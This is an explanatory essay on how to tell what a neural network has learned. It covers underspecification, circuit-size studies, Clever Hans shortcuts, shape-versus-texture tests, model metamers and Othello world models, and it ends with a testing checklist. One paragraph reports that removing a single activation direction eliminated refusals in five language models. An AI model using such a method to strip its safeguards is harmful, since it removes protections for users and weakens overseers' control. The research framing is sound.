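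Networks can differ internally in ways that no test of inputs and outputs can detect. Suppose one network averages all 3,072 values of an image in a single unit, while another averages the top and bottom halves in two units and adds the results. The two networks give the same answer for every image, attacked or not, so they rely on the same non-robust feature even though their internal features differ. Silencing the single unit reduces the first network to chance accuracy, but silencing one of the two units leaves the second network correct more than 99.99% of the time.

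### Equal scores, different behaviour on new data

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

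β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, the growth rate is 0.2 per day. It is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Early case counts therefore can't tell these two epidemics apart, but in the first, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second under 5%.

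Something similar happens in image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and tested them on several kinds of image, including ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
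| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

On pixelated images, the networks' scores varied about 24 times as much as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images was little help in predicting its score on the distorted ones. Larger networks that had first trained on 300 million other images were more accurate, but their scores also varied far more on some distortions than on ordinary images.

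The networks also differed on the ordinary test, although their scores were almost equal. On average, two of the ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. Researchers could find these differences without further testing by comparing the labels image by image, because they already have the labels when they compute the scores.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the wrong feature helps predict the label in the training data. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer, so any network that scored as well as possible on those photographs would use them, and would fail in the same way on photographs without ink. An underspecified training procedure may produce some networks that handle the new data well,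 but the test score can't show which.

This matters when a hospital switches to a new type of camera. The team trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting point of the last phase of training. The networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks had similarly reliable confidence scores on the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their scores differed markedly on the fifth. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but the team estimated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

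A theoretical result in the same paper is closer to adversarial examples. It concerns networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and fixed. Two such networks can have the same test error, yet a small shift applied to every input can triple the error of one and hardly affect the other. The shift has to be designed for one network's random weights, so the weakness resembles an adversarial bug. An ordinary test score therefore can't show which bugs a network has.

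### Two ways to draw a skull

No one can test an image classifier on every possible image. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of a point in the picture and returns the colour there, so running it on every point draws the whole picture and shows nearly everything the network does. The researchers could also draw a picture of each hidden unit by plotting its activation at every point.

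Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed each visitor 15 pictures, and the visitor chose one or more favourites. The site then mutated the networks that generated the chosen pictures, combining them first if there were several, to produce the next 15. Visitors could follow whatever interested them without a fixed goal, which researchers call open-ended search, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

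Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, the two networks produced pictures that looked identical.

The hidden units of the two networks looked very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and continued through the later ones, and different units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units showed an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull matched only in the final picture.

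The team calls the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network uses several separate mechanisms for one concept, as when it computes the left and right sides of a symmetrical face independently. "Entangled" means that things that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has a single mechanism for each concept and keeps independent concepts separate.

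Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network for the skull, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the evolved network for an apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing a single weight in the trained networks usually distorted the picture, and in the skull it broke the symmetry. They chose the published examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and released the rest.

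One objection is that the trained network might be just as well organised along directions that combine several units. Rotating each layer's activations to line up with their main directions of variation made the patterns only slightly more orderly. The trained network's skull image also still fell apart when the team changed the weights along random directions, which doesn't favour single units. Networks with ReLU units, which are more typical of modern systems, also gave disorganised results.

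The comparison covers only three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) and uses tiny networks. Evolved networks had already drawn all three, so each was certain to have a tidy evolved solution. A fairer comparison would use target pictures that came from neither method. The cause of the difference is also uncertain. In an earlier study that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to match a fixed target, so the lack of a goal may matter more than the use of evolution.

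The two networks may also behave differently at some positions. Training matched the colours on a grid of 256 by 256 points, but each network also accepts positions between those points and beyond the edge of the picture. The trained network's hidden units contain a lot of fine, irregular detail, and some of it might appear in the output at those positions.

### Does the skull tell us about large models?

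Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, and that it limits how well they generalise and learn new things. Much of their evidence comes from inconsistent answers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. They conclude that it used different procedures for the two sums.

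A single procedure for addition could produce the same mistake if the model sometimes misread a number before adding. GPT-4 got these sums right. Kumar and colleagues say this might mean that the model had unified its methods, or that it had learned enough separate ones to cover more cases. That is reasonable, but answers alone can't test the hypothesis if wrong ones count in its favour and right ones don't count against it.

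The studies of internal mechanisms that the paper cites are more relevant. Some found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules that each apply to a limited range of numbers. This suggests that fracture can occur in large models, but it doesn't show how common fracture is or whether it harms them. A direct test of harm could start by training both skull networks to draw a related picture and comparing how quickly they learn.

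### One attention head or five

He and colleagues measured internal differences without relying on how tidy a picture looks. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to classify the number of 1s so far in a sequence as odd or even. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in their hidden units. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy.

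To find out which units carried this information, the team used interchange interventions. Take the sequences 101010 and 100010, which contain three and two 1s and differ only in their first three digits. The researchers ran the network on 101, replaced some of its hidden activations with those from 100, and then fed it the remaining 010. If the replaced units carry the count, the network should now output "even".

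Every set of units was tested on all 512 combinations of three-digit starts and endings. The circuit size was defined as the smallest number of units that worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two units, nineteen had a size of three, and one had a size of four.

Language models with similar scores can also work differently inside. The developers of Pythia-160m, which has 144 attention heads, trained it ten times with different random seeds. He and colleagues tested the ten runs on a task where the model must work out whether Mary or John receives the milk. All ten were between 91% and 99% accurate. One head was enough to carry the answer in two runs, while four runs needed two heads and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set found had five heads, but the exhaustive check had ruled out only single heads and pairs, so three or four heads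 might be enough. That run was 97% accurate, compared with 99% for a run that needed one head.

Circuit size depends on a threshold, so it can exaggerate a small difference. If the best pair of heads works 89.9% of the time in one run and 90.1% in another, the first run needs at least three heads and the second needs two. But the extreme runs differ widely even without a threshold. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

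The circuit can also change during training while the score barely changes. In the run the team followed most closely, accuracy never dropped below 94% after step 20,000. Meanwhile, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% of prompts to 29%. An explanation of the network from the middle of training could therefore be wrong by the end.

These results show that training runs spread the same information over different numbers of components. The runs could still use the same algorithm, since five heads in one run might split a calculation that one head does in another.

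### When the outputs match exactly

The Pythia runs had different accuracies, so their outputs must differ on some prompts. He and colleagues also constructed two systems that give the same output for every input, as long as the observer reads the output after exactly two steps.

The first system is recurrent and has four units. At each step, a unit switches on if an odd number of the other three are on, although it sometimes makes a mistake. After two steps, the starting values of the other units cancel out, and unit 1 returns to its own starting value 57.8% of the time. The second system is a chain in which unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2, each correctly about 69.7% of the time. Unit 3 matches the starting value of unit 1 if both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

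0.697² + 0.303² = 0.578

An observer who sets the starting values and reads only this output will see the same probabilities from both systems, however often the test is repeated. Recording one of the units in between distinguishes the systems. After about 17 trials, the expected evidence favours the true system by 20 to 1. Reading the outputs after one or three steps would also reveal a difference. A claim that no input can distinguish two systems is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the observer may record and when.

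The example generalizes. Any recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward counterpart that gives the same outputs after a chosen number of steps. The counterpart has one layer for the starting state and one for each step, so it needs more units.

### How much evidence a claim needs

Looking inside a network gives useful evidence, but researchers can run only a finite number of interventions. He and colleagues proved a lower limit on how many they need:

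average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D\*

Here α is the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim if it is false. D\* is the information distance from the actual mechanism to the nearest one that would make the claim false. It measures how much evidence an average trial provides against that alternative when the researcher chooses the best experiments. The limit applies to any procedure that is certain to confirm the claim eventually and keeps the error rate at or below α for every possible mechanism.

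Take the claim that some set of at most three heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts, and suppose that the best set actually works on 95%. The nearest alternative is that it works on exactly 90%. Each success is 0.95/0.90, or 1.056, times as likely under the true rate as under the alternative, and each failure is 0.05/0.10, or half, as likely. Averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios gives

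D\* = 0.95 × ln(1.056) + 0.05 × ln(0.5) ≈ 0.0167

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is ln 20, or about 3.00. Dividing by 0.0167 gives about 179 trials. The table lists the number of trials for other success rates.

| True success rate of the best set | D\* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0713 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | 179 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,230 |
| 90.5% | 0.00014 | 21,200 |
| 90% | 0 | No number is enough |

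Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. If the observer can only set the starting values of the recurrent system or the chain and read the output after two steps, D\* is zero, and the observer can't tell the two systems apart however much of that data they collect.

Researchers often estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it exceeds the threshold. When He and colleagues simulated this check with 100 prompts on six GPT-2-type models, it gave the wrong conclusion for 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, the error rate was still 16%. Errors are common because the estimate is imprecise. If a circuit works 89.5% of the time, its score on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, six times the distance to a 90% threshold. The team's procedure, which keeps collecting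 data until the evidence is strong enough, made no such error in 3,600 simulated audits.

Confirming 220 of the 223 claims about larger language models mentioned in the previous section took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The team had predicted a range for each claim, and 89% of the counts fell within it. All these claims said that at most k heads are enough, which can be proved by finding one set that is enough. Showing that no smaller set is enough takes many more interventions. Ruling out every pair of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000 per model.

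A certified claim applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those in the audit. The prompts for the name task in the GPT-2 models came from 12 sentence templates, and a set of heads that works on those might fail on ordinary prose. An explanation, like a test score, could therefore stop holding when the data changes.

### Which differences matter

An internal difference between two networks matters to someone who only uses their answers if it can change those answers on the inputs the networks receive in use. Underspecification is a practical problem because networks with the same test score can give different answers on new kinds of input, such as images from a hospital's new camera. Networks with the same ordinary score can also differ in how much they rely on non-robust features, and testing them on adversarial examples can reveal this difference without anyone looking inside them.

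Internal differences that no relevant input reveals still matter to someone who wants to change or explain a network. He and colleagues studied five language models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. After the researchers removed a single direction from the activations, the models refused at most 1.4%. The original refusal rates did not show how easily someone with access to the weights could remove this safeguard. The skull networks draw the same picture, but only one of them has a single weight that an artist could change to adjust the mouth.

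In the pixel-average example, an engineer can attack a network to find out whether it relies on the average. To remove that reliance by silencing units, the engineer also has to know whether the network computes the average in one unit or two.

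## What evidence would show what a network has learned?

A test score supports a prediction about similar data. If a classifier labels 90% of 10,000 test photographs correctly, its accuracy on further photographs from the same source is probably between 89.4% and 90.6%. That prediction holds however the classifier works, and networks with different mechanisms can get the same score. The claim that a classifier recognises dogs by their shape also implies what will happen when someone changes a dog's fur, background or outline, so it needs evidence that a test score can't provide.

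### The horse and the photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises small local patterns in different parts of an image. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. On horses, the two had almost the same average precision, 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

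The team then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's score among the pixels. The network's largest shares of the score fell on the horse and rider, while the older method's fell on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a photographer's copyright tag. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

Maps of this kind can mislead, so the team also edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older method no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older method classified the picture as a horse.

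The tag can't explain the whole score, because four fifths of the horse photographs don't have one. When the researchers grouped the maps by similarity, they found that the older method also relied on the hurdles at riding competitions. The grouping also revealed a fault in the deep network, which recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that engineers had added at the edges to make the pictures square. The team had missed this when they looked through the maps by hand.

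Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people who questioned him (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for similar faults in models trained without labels, where a fault can spread to every classifier built on the model. They built a COVID-19 detector on a network pretrained on X-rays, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. All its errors came from the smaller of two image collections, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the scans without COVID-19. The pretrained network had treated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar largely because both scans contained written annotations.

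Another of their examples is closer to non-robust features. A detector of manufacturing defects compared each picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of sound products. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. It had relied on high-frequency detail that the smoother method removed. There was no attacker, and the picture quality had improved. (*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every detector in its study sometimes relied on irrelevant parts of the image.)

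### Right once or right every time

An average score can also hide how reliable a model is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a right answer on four tries at all four variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

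If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in particular questions. A user can't identify those questions from the single-try score.

These rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

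Repeated tries and variants can rule out a lucky answer to one wording, but not a hidden cue that is present in every variant. For example, if someone tested the horse classifier on four crops of the same photograph, and all four included the corner with the copyright tag, the classifier could still be relying on the tag.

### Texture or shape?

A copyright tag is easy to cut out. Shape and texture are harder to separate because they occupy the same pixels.

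In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images whose shape and texture matched different objects, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 kinds of object. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. After training on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, the same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture isn't built into the design.

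Some networks can use only patches 9 pixels wide, with no information about how the patches fit together. One such network had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for a ResNet-50. A classifier can therefore do fairly well on this benchmark without using any object's overall shape.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion. They point out that style transfer also repaints the background, so texture fills more of the picture, and that it can copy pieces of contour along with the texture. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

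Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained for people and two ResNet-50s.

| What the researchers weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
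| Overall shape (3 × 3 grid) | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape (6 × 6 grid) | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But by their own measurements, the treatments weren't equally strong. Smoothing at nearly the same setting left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Part of the gap between 80% and 28% may reflect how much of each cue was left. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates false edges where the pieces meet.

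The two experiments could both be right, because a conflict between cues shows which one has more weight, while removing a cue shows whether the network can still classify correctly without it. In the earlier example of a network that computes 2A + B, suppose A is texture and B is shape. The network follows texture whenever the two disagree, but without texture it can still get the right answer from shape.

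### Does the test measure shape?

Psychologists have long faced this problem with qualities they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers should judge a test of such a quality by a set of related predictions. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire should rise before an exam, fall after effective treatment and agree with other signs of anxiety. A test's construct validity is the extent to which it measures the quality it is meant to measure. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory of anxiety may be wrong, so one prediction is rarely enough.

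Bean, Kearns and colleagues applied this idea to AI in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language model benchmarks and found that common choices of task and scoring method undermined the claims researchers based on the results.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise similar doubts about the images of cats in elephant skin in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. One concerns the score, which is the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%, although the second is far better at using both cues.

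This matters because most of the networks' answers match neither the shape nor the texture. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. The reported preference for texture is therefore based on about a quarter of their answers. People also disagreed about which textures they were seeing, with an agreement score of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

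Kim and colleagues propose testing shape and texture on separate images and scoring each separately. The two scores show how well a network uses each cue, which the ratio does not. But the shape test uses ten classes and the texture test uses ten others, so a difference between the scores could also arise because one set of classes is harder.

### Images that match inside the network

All these tests start from a cue that somebody has thought of. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that doesn't need one. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the image until one layer's activations match those for a chosen photograph. Ilyas and colleagues matched activations in the same way to make their robust dataset, but they didn't start from noise.

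Feather and colleagues call the result a model metamer, after the term for different mixtures of light that look the same to people. Every later layer depends only on the matched layer's output, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They easily recognised those that matched an early layer, which looked much like the original photographs. With those that matched the last layers of ten standard vision networks, they did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results, as did vision networks trained without labels.

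These results show that the networks can label an image "dog" when it contains nothing that people would recognise as a dog. They also show that a single test of shape can establish little. Training on repainted photographs makes a network classify by shape much more often in cue conflicts, but it didn't make the metamers any easier for people to recognise.

Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too, so the differences a network ignores are partly specific to that network. Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, though late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers.

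Like the optimised images of single units, metamers can contain patterns that rarely occur in photographs, so an unrecognisable metamer doesn't show which cue the network normally uses. Passing the test is even weaker evidence of what a network has learned. Feather and colleagues note that a model that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer is the original image.

### What a model assumes about a new task

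Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test a model by giving it a little data from a new task and seeing how it predicts the rest. A few examples always fit many rules, just as the emeralds examined so far fit both "green" and "grue". The rules a model tends to use are its inductive bias, and they show what it has carried over from earlier training.

Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

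F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Finally, they searched for the formula that best described the model's answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). None of them had the force falling with the square of the distance. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to the correct law.

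The comparison model had an advantage. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the transformer had little chance of inferring it from positions alone. But the distance can be calculated from the positions, so the difficulty of inferring mass doesn't explain why the inverse-square rule was missing. The experiment is good evidence that the transformer did not acquire a law of gravity that it could reuse, but it doesn't show how the transformer predicted the orbits so well.

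For simpler worlds, Vafa and colleagues use two scores. In one such world, a marker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences "R" and "R, R, L" both leave it at position 2. They assign a random 0 or 1 to each position, train the model on a few sequences with these labels, and test it on others. A model that tracks the marker should give the same answer for sequences that end in the same place and tend to give different answers for sequences that end in different places. On this line, a transformer scored 0.48 out of 1 for same-place consistency, and the four other architectures scored between 0.57 and 0.78.

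### Othello boards and world models

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flipping their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and others trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board. Using probes, they could still decode the contents of each square from the network's activations. When they altered the activations so that the probes decoded a different board, the predicted moves changed to match that board. The network was therefore using the information the probes had decoded.

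Vafa and colleagues note that a probe's results also depend on whether researchers describe the squares as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent. A failed probe may only mean that the network encodes the board differently from how the researchers described it.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later built a general definition on this kind of work. Let z be a layer's activations and w the state of the world. The layer contains a world model if

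g(z) = φ(w)

where φ (phi) reduces the world to a simpler description, such as the Othello board, and g is a simple function, such as a linear probe. They add further conditions:

- The model is learned if an equally simple function fails on the raw input, as in their check for probes.
- It is emergent if no simple function can read it from the output. A dog classifier's last layers must contain the answer "dog", so finding it there means little.
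- It is causal if the description predicts some aspect of the output, including after an intervention. In practice it rarely determines the whole output.
- It is local if all this holds only for some inputs.

Accurate prediction is not enough under this definition. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it is unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game.

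Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello, with less encouraging results. Their trained models nearly always chose legal moves (the paper gives both "≈ 90%" and "nearly 100%"). But when they trained an Othello transformer further on random labels for boards, its earlier training didn't help. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.71 for a transformer without the Othello training. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the other transformer. They also trained models to draw the board, and even the wrong drawings often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

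The studies are compatible because they test different things. The 2022 intervention tested how a trained network chooses moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network learns next when its weights change. A network could use the board to choose a move without relying on it in a new task. It could also use the board for some moves and rough rules for others, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite evidence of such rules in the original Othello network. A test of whether a network "has learned the board" therefore needs to specify which use of the board it measures.

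### Are behavioural tests enough?

Many engineers would say that none of this requires looking inside a network. Vafa and colleagues make part of that case, arguing that the internal workings of large models are hard to understand and that an explanation of them may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. A hospital mainly wants to know whether a classifier works on its own scans, and it can find out by testing enough of them. The look-up table is also less troubling on this view, because the person using it loses nothing if its answer is right in every position.

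Several of the faults described above could be detected from the networks' behaviour alone. Scoring the two X-ray collections separately would have revealed the 40% false alarm rate, and changing the resizing method was enough to reveal the defect detector's fault.

It is hard to vary the tests enough, because somebody has to think of each variation. Nobody removed the copyright tag from the horse photographs until a map highlighted it. Researchers can use inspection to choose the next behavioural test, which can then show whether the inspection was right.

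Varied behavioural tests are probably enough for choosing between classifiers when the use is known and fresh data is plentiful. They are less adequate when failures are rare and serious, when an attacker chooses the inputs, or when engineers want to change how the network works. The claim that a network classifies "by shape" is about what causes its answers, so behavioural tests support it only if they change the shape while keeping other cues fixed, or the reverse.

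### A checklist for "this classifier recognises dogs by shape"

An engineer should define the claim precisely before testing it. Here, "shape" means the arrangement of contours that shows a dog's form, including its outline and parts such as the ears. The claim is that the classifier labels ordinary photographs "dog" mainly because of this arrangement. If the classifier recognises 95% of dogs in the usual test, for example, the engineer should also decide in advance how large a drop from that rate would count as failure.

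1. Collect photographs from other people and other cameras, and score dogs on grass, on sofas and in snow separately. If accuracy falls to 50% in one group where the dogs are just as easy to see, the classifier needs something besides their shape.

2. Remove the dogs and fill the gaps with background, then paste the dogs into scenes typical of other classes. The claim fails if the classifier often answers "dog" when there is no dog, or stops recognising dogs in the new scenes. The engineer should do the same with any tag or border that a map highlights.

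3. Weaken texture, colour and contours separately, using at least two methods for each, and measure how much of each cue is left. If losing half the texture costs more accuracy than losing half the contour information, shape isn't the main cue.

4. Give dogs the texture of other objects, check that people can recognise both cues, and count every answer over the full list of labels. The claim fails if the classifier names the texture more often than the dog. If it usually names neither, shape alone is not enough for it in these images.

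5. Attack the photographs within a budget of 4/255, which leaves the visible contours in place. If the label changes, the classifier is responding to something other than the shape people see. To find out whether that is a real pattern, the engineer can build a shifted-target dataset from such attacks and train a new network on it. If the new network recognises real dogs, dogs have useful non-robust features that the classifier can respond to, so shape is at best part of the explanation. If it doesn't, the attacks may exploit a bug in the way the classifier detects shape.

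6. Start from noise and match a late layer's activations for a dog photograph. If people can't find a dog in the result, the engineer has to give up the stronger claim that only a dog's shape produces the answer. The standard networks that Feather and colleagues tested would fail here.

7. Train the classifier further on a few invented animals whose shape and texture both predict a new label, then test it on animals that combine the shape of one with the texture of another. If the new label follows the texture, the classifier hasn't carried over a preference for shape.

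8. Look for internal features that carry the contours, and check that the same kind of probe fails on raw pixels and on an untrained network. Then take a dog and a cat with similar fur, and replace the contour features in the cat's activations with those from the dog. If the answer stays "cat", those features don't carry the shape information that decides the label. If it changes to "dog", the engineer still has to rule out a dormant pathway, and the claim fails if the effect disappears once that pathway is blocked.
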